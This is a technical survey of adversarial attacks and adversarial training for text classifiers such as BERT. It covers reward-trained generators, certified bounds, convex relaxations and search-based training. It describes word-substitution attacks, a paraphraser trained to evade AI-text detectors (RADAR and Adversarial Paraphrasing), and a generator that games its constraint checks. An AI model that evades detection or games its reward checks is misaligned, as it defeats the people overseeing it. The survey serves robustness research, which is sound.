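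The generator in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), which also uses the Gumbel-softmax, tended to write texts that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. This was partly why many of them didn't clearly keep their original sentiment. In one version, only 12% did, and for 80% the sentiment was unclear. Xu, Zhong and colleagues then aimed for a probability of about 0.6 on the wrong label instead of 1, and the share that kept their sentiment rose to 46%. Using word vectors that separate antonyms and copying most words from the original raised it to 68%. The classifier's accuracy under attack was between 74% and 78% in all these versions, so the gain didn't come from a much weaker attack. However, aiming for 0.6 conflicts with the inner maximisation, because it steers the generator away from the highest loss.

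Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, give zero reward to any text that fails a constraint, which is the rule that would restore the lower bound if the tests were perfect. They start from a pretrained paraphrasing model and update it with the policy gradient. Separate networks check that the rewrite doesn't contradict the original, has a similar meaning and is acceptable English. A further penalty grows as the generator's word probabilities move away from those of the original paraphraser. If $V$ is the fall in the probability of the correct label, a text that passes every check earns

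$$r = \max\big(0,\ \min(10,\ 35V)\big).$$

The reward reaches its cap when $V$ is about 0.29. A rewrite that lowers the correct label's probability from 0.95 to 0.66 therefore gets the same reward as one that lowers it to zero, even though the classifier still labels the first rewrite correctly. The cap keeps extreme rewrites from dominating the training, but it also means that the reward does not train the generator to find the maximum loss.

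During development, the generator found many ways around the checks. It produced fragments such as "safe conduct.", added phone numbers, switched into French and contradicted the original. It also put "although" at the start of a review and "nonetheless" at the end. Roth and colleagues added rules against very short texts and such contrast phrases but did not block other tricks. In a blind check by three of the researchers, 59% of the final generator's examples for financial news kept their original label, compared with 50% for the most successful search attack and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. The check covered only 41 original sentences. One rewrite that Roth and colleagues present as close in meaning changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?" The task was to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for, so the correct label has probably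 changed.

### What a generator costs

The generator of Roth and colleagues writes 48 candidates per text, which takes 48 classifier runs, and succeeds if any candidate fools the classifier and passes the checks. In the best of several training runs, it succeeded on 85.5% of film-review snippets and 88.1% of financial news sentences, but results varied widely with the random seed. (The paper's text gives 61.9% and 82.0%, but its tables consistently give the higher figures.) The strongest search attack succeeded on 93.9% and 91.2%, using an average of 976 and 1,331 classifier runs per text. Under the same constraints, TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% and 50.9%, using an average of 52 and 72 runs.

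This comparison leaves out the runs used in training. For each training example, every epoch uses one rewrite for the update and 48 more to refresh the baseline. With 2,972 film-review snippets and the maximum of 100 epochs, that comes to about 14.6 million runs. Each attack by the trained generator uses about 930 fewer runs than the strongest search, so the generator would have to attack nearly 16,000 texts to make up for its training. Early stopping would lower this number.

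Ren and colleagues reported that their generator took 0.014 seconds per example, compared with 0.05 seconds for TextBugger, an attack that misspells words or replaces them with synonyms. Training the generator took about one hour for film-review snippets and three for IMDB. Including that training time, the generator becomes faster than TextBugger after about 100,000 examples for the snippets and 300,000 for IMDB. An adversarial training run could use 300,000 examples by making 12 passes through IMDB's 25,000 training reviews. But the classifier changes during such a run, so the generator has to keep learning too.

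### Training the classifier on generated texts

Ren and colleagues used their examples for offline augmentation, adding 4,000 generated texts to the film-review data and 8,000 to IMDB, then retraining the classifier. Its accuracy on other adversarial texts from the same generator rose from 0% to over 90%, with no loss on real reviews. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the generator had been trained to fool the old classifier and was not retrained against the new one. The new classifier could also have done well by recognising the generator's style and reversing the answer it would otherwise give, since with two labels, every text that fooled the old classifier has the label that classifier rejected.

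The generator produced the texts from random vectors rather than from particular reviews, so they also don't approximate the inner maximum for any training example. They are extra data from a region where the old classifier was weak.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *LexicalAT*, had already trained a generator and a classifier together. Their generator doesn't write text. It reads a sentence and marks each word with one of five actions: keep it, or replace it with a broader term, a narrower term, a synonym or a "neighbour" that shares the same broader term, as "fox" and "wolf" do. WordNet then supplies the new word. The reward is

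$$r = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x'),$$

which is the rise in the loss. There is no penalty for changed meaning, so everything depends on whether WordNet's replacements keep the label.

The classifier first learns from the original data, and the generator then practises against it for three epochs. After that, each training step has four parts:

1. The generator samples actions for a sentence and WordNet produces the altered text.
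2. The classifier's loss on this text gives the reward, and the generator takes a policy-gradient step.
3. The classifier takes a step on the altered text with the original label.
4. The classifier takes a step on the original sentence, so that it doesn't forget the real data.

This is online adversarial training that uses a single altered text per sentence instead of a search. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test sentences and on versions altered by a generator that had trained against the same type of classifier. SST-5 has the same kind of sentences as SST-2 but five labels.

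| Data and classifier | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, *LexicalAT* | Altered, ordinary training | Altered, *LexicalAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, recurrent | 80.6% | 81.6% | 69.9% | 76.4% |
| SST-2, convolutional | 80.6% | 81.6% | 68.0% | 76.3% |
| SST-5, recurrent | 40.5% | 42.0% | 35.2% | 38.7% |
| SST-5, convolutional | 40.8% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 39.0% |
| Film-review snippets, recurrent | 75.9% | 76.1% | 69.1% | 71.4% |
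| Film-review snippets, convolutional | 75.9% | 76.2% | 61.9% | 71.2% |

Training recovered part of the lost accuracy in every case. The classifiers also gained 2 to 8 points on texts from the generator that had trained against the other type of network, so they hadn't adapted to just one generator. But both generators use the same five actions and write each text without search. Xu, Zhao and colleagues didn't test the classifiers against a search attack, such as the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain against one.

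The gains on unaltered sentences are less certain. Xu, Zhao and colleagues also trained with one action removed at a time, and in five of the six cases above, the reported accuracy is the highest of the five variants. On SST-2 and the film-review snippets, the convolutional classifier did slightly worse with all five actions than with ordinary training. Some of the generated texts are also poor, such as "the most fail woody allen film ever".

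Xu, Zhong and colleagues also trained a classifier alongside their generator, and report that it resisted several attacks better than one trained by offline augmentation. Their procedure differs somewhat from the min-max game. The generator attacks a frozen copy of the original classifier, and the steps that train the new classifier update both networks to lower its loss, so in those steps the generator helps the classifier instead of exposing its weaknesses.

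### A repeated game for dialogue

In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a discriminator to tell human replies in Reddit conversations from machine-written ones. In this task, the generator can't change the correct label because everything it writes is machine-written, so no filter on meaning is necessary. The perturbation set contains every reply the generator can produce.

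Training alternates between an attack phase and a defence phase. In the attack phase, the generator learns by policy gradient until the discriminator's accuracy falls below a threshold or training reaches a step limit. The generator's reward is the discriminator's score, and the baseline is the mean score of the sampled replies, as in the worked update. In the defence phase, the discriminator trains on the generator's replies until its accuracy recovers.

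Gao and colleagues changed the usual GAN procedure in three ways:

- The generator returns to its pretrained state before each attack. Otherwise, a generator that has learned to win with ungrammatical replies is hard to bring back to fluent ones.
- The discriminator trains on the replies from all earlier rounds, so that it doesn't forget old attacks.
- A second network scores how well a reply fits its conversation, and the sampling temperature varies at random. Without these measures, the generator settled on much the same reply for most conversations.

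The table gives the discriminator's accuracy. The first row shows its lowest accuracy against the generators from the game. The GPT-3 replies come from a larger language model that was not used in training.

| Source of the replies | Ordinary training | Plain GAN | Without the third change | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generators, worst case | 51.8% | 41.0% | 35.0% | 85.3% |
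| GPT-3, likeliest words | 69.9% | 78.0% | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3, sampled words | 46.0% | 58.9% | 54.6% | 62.6% |

The plain GAN did worse than ordinary training in the first row because its discriminator learned to resist the latest generator but lost its accuracy on earlier ones. The full method needed about 30 rounds before accuracy stayed above 75%, and training took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. The GPT-3 rows are the best evidence in this line of work that training against a generator helps with texts from another source. However, GPT-3's texts weren't designed to fool the discriminator, and 62.6% isn't far above guessing.

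*RADAR* (2023) applies a similar game to detecting AI-written text. A paraphraser rewrites machine-written passages and learns from the detector's score, using a version of the policy gradient that limits the size of each update. The detector then trains on human texts, the original machine texts and the paraphrases. In one test, a different paraphraser, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rewrote texts from the news dataset XSum without feedback from any detector. *RADAR*'s detector did 16.6% and 59.5% better on these texts than two earlier detectors, according to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023). *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) instead used a trained detector's scores to steer the paraphrasing, which significantly reduced *RADAR*'s detection rate.

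## Bounds and continuous relaxations, 2019 to 2022

A generator has to keep learning as the classifier changes, and a search has to start again at every training step. From 2019, researchers tried to avoid this repeated work by replacing the choice among words with a problem over continuous vectors, which interval arithmetic or gradient ascent can handle in a few passes through the model. Some of these methods compute a certified bound, while others look for a high loss among vectors that mostly don't correspond to any word.

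### A box around the candidates

Interval bound propagation, a method from computer vision, calculates how far each number inside a network can move when the input varies. Jia and colleagues applied it to text in 2019, as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. Jia and colleagues take the embeddings of all the candidate replacements for a word and find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These limits form a box that contains every candidate's embedding.

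In the earlier example, "amazing" is at (1, 0), "extraordinary" at (0, 1) and "wonderful" at (0.7, 0.2). Both coordinates range from 0 to 1, so the box has its centre $c$ at (0.5, 0.5) and a radius $r$ of 0.5 in each direction. A unit in a linear layer, with weights $a$ and bias $b$, then stays within

$$a\cdot c + b\ \pm\ |a|\cdot r.$$

Suppose a classifier's only input is this word, and its first layer computes $z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. The formula gives $0.5 \pm 1$ for $z_1$ and $0 \pm 1$ for $z_2$. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so its outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie in [0, 1.5] and [0, 1]. If the score for "positive" is $s = 3h_1 + h_2 - 1$, it lies in [−1, 4.5]. The loss $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$ is highest at $s = -1$, so the certified bound is $U = \ln(1 + e)$, or about 1.31.

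The three real words score 1.5, 0.5 and 0.7, all above zero, so the classifier is right whichever word the attacker chooses. The true maximum loss is 0.47, for "extraordinary". The bound can't be used to prove either fact because the box includes the corner (0, 0), which matches no word and has a score of −1.

Jia and colleagues reduce the problem by passing each embedding through a learned linear layer and a ReLU before they draw the box. Doing the same with the example's first layer puts $h_1$ between 0.4 and 0.5 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. The score is then at least 0.2, which certifies the classifier with a bound of 0.60. Without this step, Jia and colleagues could certify at most 52.2% of the development reviews.

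### Training on the bound

The trainer minimises a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the bound,

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \kappa\,U(\theta, x, y).$$

The bound $U$ is computed by ordinary arithmetic on the model's weights, so backpropagation can lower it directly without a search. Because the bound is certified, it is never below the discrete maximum. Jia and colleagues began with a box shrunk to the original word and grew it to full size, because starting at full size lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. An epoch took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

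The table gives results on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews that the model classifies correctly and for which the bound proves that no permitted change to the text alters the prediction.

| Classifier and training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Convolutional, random substitutions added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
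| Convolutional, trained on the bound | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Bag of words, trained on the bound | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| Recurrent, trained on the bound | 63.0% | 64.7% |

True robust accuracy lies between the two columns. For the convolutional classifier trained on the bound, it is known to within one percentage point, even though the median review had $10^{31}$ permitted versions. For the one trained with random substitutions, it could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. Computing the certificates took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

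Against models trained on the bound, the genetic attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed, so combining many small changes no longer helped.

Training for the guarantee lowered the convolutional classifier's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The classifier reached only 86% even on its training reviews, and making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might help. A loose bound penalises the model for vectors that no attacker can produce, which would explain at least part of the drop in accuracy.

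### The bound beside the exact maximum

The box allows every word to change at once. Huang and colleagues wanted to allow at most $\delta$ substitutions, so they used a tighter region. They take each text with one substitution and move it $\delta$ times as far from the original in the embedding space. The region is the convex hull of these points and the original, meaning all their weighted averages. A text with $\delta$ substitutions is the plain average of $\delta$ stretched points, so it lies inside. The region also contains points where a single word has moved $\delta$ times as far as a substitution would move it, so the result is again an overestimate.

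Huang and colleagues kept their perturbation sets small enough to run the classifier on every permitted text, so they could compute exact robust accuracy, which shows how much an attack misses. The results below are for SST sentences with up to three changes, either adjacent-key typos or synonym substitutions. The second row of each group shows a model trained with HotFlip searching for an adversarial example at every step.

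| Training | Unaltered | Under HotFlip | Under every permitted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors: ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Typing errors: HotFlip examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Typing errors: bound | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Synonyms: ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Synonyms: HotFlip examples | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Synonyms: bound | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The model trained on HotFlip examples appeared 74.9% robust to typing errors, but its exact robust accuracy was 25.8%. One error that HotFlip missed was "sern" in "you've sern them a million times". Training on the bound instead almost tripled exact robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points. For synonyms, it raised exact robust accuracy by only 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.3. Typing errors allowed up to 1.4 million versions of a sentence and synonyms at most 5,136, so the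 bound helped more when the search had more versions to miss.

### Why the bounds fail in deep transformers

These classifiers had few layers. Interval arithmetic treats the outputs of a layer as if they could vary independently, and the error grows with each layer. In the example, it allowed a score of 4.5, which needs $h_1 = 1.5$ and $h_2 = 1$. No input produces both, because $h_1 = 1.5$ occurs only at (1, 1) and $h_2 = 1$ only at (1, 0).

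A linear layer that turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ returns the original vector when applied twice, but each application multiplies the width of the intervals by $\sqrt{2}$. After 24 such layers, the intervals are 4,096 times too wide, even though the output equals the input.

Transformers such as BERT make this worse through attention. An attention layer multiplies uncertain numbers together, passes the results through a softmax and mixes information from all positions in the text. Interval rules exist for each operation, but they don't account for how the positions depend on one another. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first verification method for these networks, which accounts for some of these dependencies and obtains much tighter bounds. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried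 plain interval propagation on BERT and got no usable certificate because the intervals grew exponentially with depth.

Progress since then has been slow. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightened the bounds for softmax but left tight convex bounds for the products to future work. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still covers only encoders, the part of the transformer that classifiers such as BERT use.

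*SAFER* (2020) uses a vote instead of propagation. It makes many versions of the text by replacing words at random, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common label. Changing a word of the input changes only part of the pool of random versions, so no permitted text can shift any label's share of the vote by more than a computable amount $q$. If the correct label leads by more than $2q$ on the original text, no permitted text can change the prediction. This guarantee covers the vote, not the underlying classifier. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, the random replacements connect many unrelated words, and *SAFER* gained some robustness only by lowering clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

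### Searching some changes and bounding others

A trainer can also combine a search with a bound, as in A3T, the method from *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). The trainer divides the permitted transformations into two groups by hand, for example typing errors to search and synonyms to bound. For each text $a$ tried in the search, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound $U(a)$ on the loss after any further transformation from the other group. The model then trains on the highest $U(a)$ found.

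If the search enumerates all its texts, this number is at least as high as the true maximum. If it uses HotFlip instead, the number can be too low because HotFlip missed a text, or too high because the intervals were loose. Enumeration gave the most robust models but works only when the searched group is small. The combination did better than either part alone on networks whose first layer is linear or convolutional, but the method doesn't extend to recurrent networks.

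### Mixtures of synonyms

Much of the box is far from any candidate. The smallest convex region that contains all the candidates for a word is their convex hull. Every point in it is a mixture

$$v = \sum_j w_j\, e_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of candidate $j$. Gradient ascent can adjust the weights $w_j$ to raise the loss. If a softmax computes them from unrestricted numbers, they always remain valid and no projection is necessary.

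A mixture of words can give the model a higher loss than any of the words alone. In the example, two thirds of "wonderful" and one third of "extraordinary" gives the point (0.467, 0.467). The linear layer's output there is the weighted average of its outputs for the two words, which for $z_2$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = 0$. When the words are used separately, "wonderful" adds 0.5 to the score through $h_2$, and the ReLU sets the −1 from "extraordinary" to zero. In the mixture, the two weighted values cancel before the ReLU. The score falls to 0.3 and the loss rises to 0.55, compared with 0.47 for the worst real word.

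If the loss is a convex function of each word's embedding, as it is for a linear classifier, its maximum over the convex hull equals its maximum over real words, because a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the hull and every corner is a real word. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex in this way, so the maximum over the hull can exceed the discrete maximum. Gradient ascent may also stop at a local peak below both, so the loss used in training is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the discrete maximum.

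*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, starts with random mixtures of synonym embeddings, with weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's parameter controls whether mixtures lie near one word or near the average of all. Gradient steps then adjust the mixtures to raise the loss, and the classifier trains on every point along the way. Each update moves the embeddings of all the synonyms in the mixture together, whereas training on a single substitute moves only that word's embedding.

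At test time, the classifier averages its predictions over 16 random mixtures around the words it receives. If an attacker has replaced a word, these mixtures include neighbours of the replacement, which may not be neighbours of the original. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on a larger hull that includes neighbours of neighbours. In their ablation on IMDB, accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.4% with the full method, 30.4% without the larger hull and 40.8% without the gradient steps. On a recurrent classifier, the method reached 77.2% under attack and 88.2% on unaltered reviews, compared with 64.3% and 76.8% for interval bounds. Part of the gain could come from a weakened attack, because random predictions at test time may have obscured the effect of single replacements, as dropout did in Lei and colleagues' experiments.

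Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, keep the mixtures closer to real words. Their method, ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), subtracts a penalty from the loss during the search. The penalty is a constant $\alpha$ times the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j w_j \ln w_j$, which is zero when one word has all the weight. In the example, the mixture has an entropy of 0.64, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ its value falls from 0.55 to 0.43, below the 0.47 for "extraordinary" alone.

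With a convolutional classifier on IMDB, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 increased accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%, and accuracy under the genetic attack from 75.1% to 78.2%. At $\alpha = 15$, accuracy under the genetic attack fell to 76.1%. Dong and colleagues explain that the search then emphasizes sparsity too much to find strong perturbations. This is probably because entropy rises steeply as soon as a second word gets any weight, which can keep the search stuck at the word where it started.

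They compared several training methods on a recurrent IMDB classifier:

| Training | Unaltered | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Embeddings perturbed within a ball, as by Miyato and colleagues | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box with interval bounds | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Real words chosen by first-order score | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| ASCC | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

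ASCC did best under both attacks. Choosing real words by first-order score also did better than the box here, except that with a convolutional classifier it reached only 51.2% under the genetic attack, compared with 75.0% for the box and 78.2% for ASCC. But only the box comes with a certificate, and an exhaustive search could reverse the three-point difference between the box and ASCC on that classifier.

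Much of ASCC's robustness comes from its embeddings. When Dong and colleagues froze them and trained a new recurrent classifier on top in the ordinary way, the classifier was 73.4% accurate under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for one using standard word vectors. On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%, a much larger drop than for the smaller networks.

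*Less is More* (2023) does this kind of training without computing a gradient with respect to the weights. It instead shifts weight towards substitutes that make the text's word sequences rarer, which approximates the maximum loss only to the extent that rare wording has a high loss.

### Perturbing the embeddings of pretrained models

Other researchers dropped the candidate lists and perturbed the embeddings of pretrained models in any direction. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) take several gradient steps on a perturbation of limited length to raise the loss. Each backward pass yields a gradient for the perturbation and one for the model's parameters. Ordinary PGD training uses the parameter gradient only at the final perturbation, while *FreeLB* averages the parameter gradients from all the steps and then updates the model once.

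Li and Qiu (2021), in *TAVAT*, make two changes that treat tokens individually. They store the last perturbation for each vocabulary token and start from it when the token appears again, instead of starting at random. They also allow larger perturbations on some tokens than on others, in proportion to how large each token's perturbation has already become.

Both methods improve accuracy on unaltered text. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, BERT's average score was 78.3 after ordinary training, 79.4 with *FreeLB* and 80.9 with *TAVAT*. Li and Qiu argue that training usually doesn't need real substitutions, which take far more computation to find. They may be right if the goal is accuracy on unaltered text. Even without searching for substitutions, *FreeLB* adds computation to training. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a logical reasoning competition,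 used it on a smaller model but dropped it on a larger one because of the extra forward passes.

A model can gain clean accuracy without becoming robust to substitutions, because the two depend on different regions of the embedding space. Training with short perturbations makes the model's output smoother near the original embeddings, which can help it with new text. But in the example, "extraordinary" is 1.41 away from "amazing", far beyond the reach of a perturbation of length 0.1. A ball large enough to include "extraordinary" extends equally far in every other direction and may also include words with the opposite meaning. The loss found in a small ball can therefore be far below the discrete maximum, while the loss found in a large ball can be far above it.

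In *TEXTGRAD*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) removed the length limit from *FreeLB* and tested the resulting BERT classifier on SST-2. Compared with ordinary training, clean accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.5%, and accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.0% to 26.2%. Under their own stronger attack, accuracy rose only from 6.0% to 7.3%.

### Rounding back to real tokens

A relaxed solution must be converted into words before it can serve as an attack, and this step can lose much of what the search gained. In the example, the worst mixture was two thirds "wonderful" and one third "extraordinary". Rounding to the word with the most weight gives "wonderful", with a loss of 0.40, even though "extraordinary" has a higher loss of 0.47. Drawing 20 words with probabilities equal to the weights would almost certainly include "extraordinary".

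TextGrad, the attack that Hou and colleagues introduced, uses such draws throughout the search. It gives each position $i$ a probability $z_i$ of changing, and each candidate $j$ at that position a probability $u_{ij}$ of being the replacement. It optimises the two together, since the best position depends on which words are available there. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw 20 real texts from the current probabilities.
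2. Run the model on each and average the gradients with respect to $z$ and $u$, treating the drawn zeros and ones as if they could vary continuously.
3. Move the probabilities along the average gradient, then project them so that each position's replacement probabilities sum to 1 and the $z_i$ sum to at most $k$.

The last condition limits only the expected number of changes, so an individual draw can contain more than $k$ changes and has to be checked. Any draw that passes is a permitted text, so TextGrad never overestimates the discrete maximum, whereas the searches over mixtures can.

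It also minimizes the margin by which the original label's raw score exceeds the next best, rather than maximizing the loss. This margin is set to zero once another label scores higher, and from then on only a penalty for poor fluency guides the search. The search may therefore return an example just across the decision boundary when one with a higher loss exists, so, like TextFooler, it suits attacks better than training.

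TextGrad succeeded in 93.5% of cases against an ordinarily trained BERT on SST-2. Greedy search over the same kind of candidate lists succeeded in 87.8%, so joint optimisation helped. HotFlip's word-level attack succeeded in 56.1%. TextGrad took 3.65 seconds per text, about three and a half times as long as TextFooler.

For training, Hou and colleagues cut the search to five steps from one starting point, then tested the model against a 20-step search from ten starting points. The table gives accuracy on SST-2. Like TextGrad, BERT-ATTACK and BAE-R take their candidates from masked language models.

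| Training of BERT | Unaltered | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | BAE-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| ASCC | 87.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 14.7% | 14.6% |
| TextFooler examples | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| TextGrad examples | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |

ASCC gave almost no protection here, despite its strong results on IMDB. Three of the attacks take substitutes from masked language models, including words outside the hulls ASCC trained on, which may explain why it failed against them. This explains less of its failure against TextFooler, whose candidates, like ASCC's, are neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space, though TextFooler allows up to 50 per word.

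Training on real tokens worked better, especially against the attack used in training. TextGrad training also beat TextFooler training on BERT-ATTACK and BAE-R, by 7 and 21 points respectively. Those two attacks share TextGrad's source of candidates, so the gain could come from familiar substitutions as much as from a better search. On AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial texts, TextFooler training was slightly ahead, 54.9% to 53.5%, but some of those texts were produced with TextFooler.

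TextGrad training lowered clean accuracy by nearly 13 points, perhaps partly because some of the masked language model's candidates made the original labels wrong.

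## Search at every training step, 2021 to 2022

A search over embeddings or mixtures avoids choosing among words, but the loss it finds may not be the loss of any real text. In 2021, two groups searched among real texts and repeated the search while the classifier trained. Ivgi and Berant attacked half of every batch, and Yoo and Qi attacked part of the data before each epoch. Both groups first had to reduce the computation the search required.

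### Choosing the position before the word

In a text with $n$ replaceable words and $K$ synonyms for each, greedy search needs $nK$ model runs to make one replacement. For an average IMDB review, this is about 350 runs. Ivgi and Berant allowed 1,000 runs per training example, enough for only two replacements, although they let the attacker replace up to 10% of the words, or about 25.

Ivgi and Berant therefore split each step in two. The search first runs the model once per position to find the most promising position, then tries the $K$ synonyms there. This takes $n + K$ runs, or about 101 for the same review, so the budget allows nine or ten steps. They call this factorising the search graph, in which each text is a node and each single replacement is an edge.

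They describe scoring a position by masking its word and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls, but in their experiments they insert a random synonym instead. Masking shows how much the model relies on a word, but an attacker needs to know how strongly the model reacts to a synonym. The random choice can miss a position where a different synonym would have been harmful. The search may find such a position later because it scores the positions again after each replacement, whereas TextFooler ranks the words only once.

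### Returning to discarded texts

Cheaper steps don't help a greedy search that has taken the wrong one. In Ivgi and Berant's earlier example, it moves to the text with a probability of 0.6 for the correct label and misses the adversarial examples that lie beyond the text at 0.65. Best-first search can go back because it stores the texts it has scored in a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to its smallest entry. It repeats three steps until it succeeds or runs out of budget:

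1. Take the text with the lowest probability out of the heap.
2. Stop if the model gives this text the wrong label.
3. Otherwise, score its positions and then the synonyms at the best position, and add the new texts to the heap.

In the example, the search opens the text at 0.6 first, as greedy search would. If every text it reaches from there has a probability above 0.65, the text at 0.65 is now the lowest in the heap. The search opens it next and finds two adversarial examples, at 0.4 and 0.45. Going back to the text at 0.65 needs no extra model runs, because the search has already scored it. But if the first branch contained many texts at 0.62, the search would open them all before the one at 0.65, and might use up its budget first.

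Without the heap, the attack succeeded less often, especially on BoolQ. Greedy search over all $nK$ replacements also did poorly, because it quickly used up its budget. Opening two texts at a time instead of one lowered the success rate at budgets of up to 2,000 runs.

Like TextFooler, best-first search stops as soon as the label changes instead of looking for the highest loss. If it runs out of budget before then, the trainer still uses the lowest-probability text found.

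### Robustness and training time

Ivgi and Berant trained BERT on SST-2 and IMDB, and the larger RoBERTa model on BoolQ, for three epochs each. To measure robust accuracy, they attacked up to 1,000 examples per dataset with both TextFooler and best-first search, allowing each attack 2,000 model runs. They counted an example as robust only if the model classified it correctly and both attacks failed.

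Before training, they checked each replacement individually for part of speech, fluency and similarity of meaning, and stored the synonyms that passed. No checking network has to run during training, which avoids the memory problem that led Yoo and Qi to generate examples between epochs. However, the filters don't check combinations, so two replacements that are acceptable separately may change the meaning together.

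The table gives robust accuracy and the training time on IMDB as a multiple of ordinary training time. "Random" adds random permitted versions of each example to the data without running the model. "Online random" draws 1,000 versions during training and uses the one for which the model gives the correct label the lowest probability.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
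| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1 |
| *FreeLB* (perturbed embeddings) | 82.1% | 62.5% | 55.8% | 1.8 |
| Random, 1 per example | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | 1.5 |
| Random, 8 per example | 83.3% | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8.0 |
| Random, 12 per example | 84.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | 11.5 |
| Offline TextFooler | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 56 |
| Offline best-first | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60 |
| Online TextFooler | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58 |
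| Online random | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 249 |
| Online best-first | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271 |

On IMDB, online best-first search raised robust accuracy by almost 38 points and accuracy on unaltered reviews from 93.4% to 94.2%. Attacking the current model mattered more than the choice of search. Moving from offline to online training added 18 points to robust accuracy with TextFooler and 25 with best-first search. Replacing TextFooler with best-first search added 5 points offline and 12 online. With TextFooler, online training took hardly any longer than offline training on IMDB, but about three times as long on BoolQ.

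The methods that train on altered texts differ by only two points on SST-2. The average sentence there has about seven versions that the cap permits, so a few random draws cover most of them. On BoolQ, online best-first search raised robust accuracy from 50.0% to 68.7% and took 216 times as long as ordinary training.

Ivgi and Berant say that all results are averages of three runs, but their table of standard deviations shows that for the slowest methods, offline and online attacks, all the IMDB results and most of the BoolQ results come from single runs. Where they repeated runs on IMDB, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 2.1 points. Online best-first search's 10-point lead over online random sampling is much larger than that, but a difference of one or two points between single runs means little.

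Training on an example takes roughly as much computation as three forward runs of the model, so a search budget of 1,000 extra forward runs per example should make training about 330 times as long. Online random sampling on IMDB made it 249 times as long, roughly in line with that estimate. A search that stops when it succeeds uses less computation against a weak model, but more as the model becomes harder to fool. In 2024, Raina and colleagues still described offline augmentation as the most common form of adversarial training for text.

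### What random sampling achieves

Training on eight random versions of each review raised robust accuracy on IMDB by about 20 points, roughly half the gain from online best-first search. This beat both kinds of offline augmentation and took about a seventh of the training time. With eight random versions, the new model trains on many more of the permitted replacements than it does with a stored adversarial example, which is a single text that was hard for the old model.

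Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common use of search for offline augmentation "seems misguided". Their results support this better for IMDB than for BoolQ, where they compare different numbers of added texts. With one added text per example, random sampling reached 52.2% on BoolQ and offline best-first search reached 62.3%. Random sampling needed about eight to twelve texts per example to match that result.

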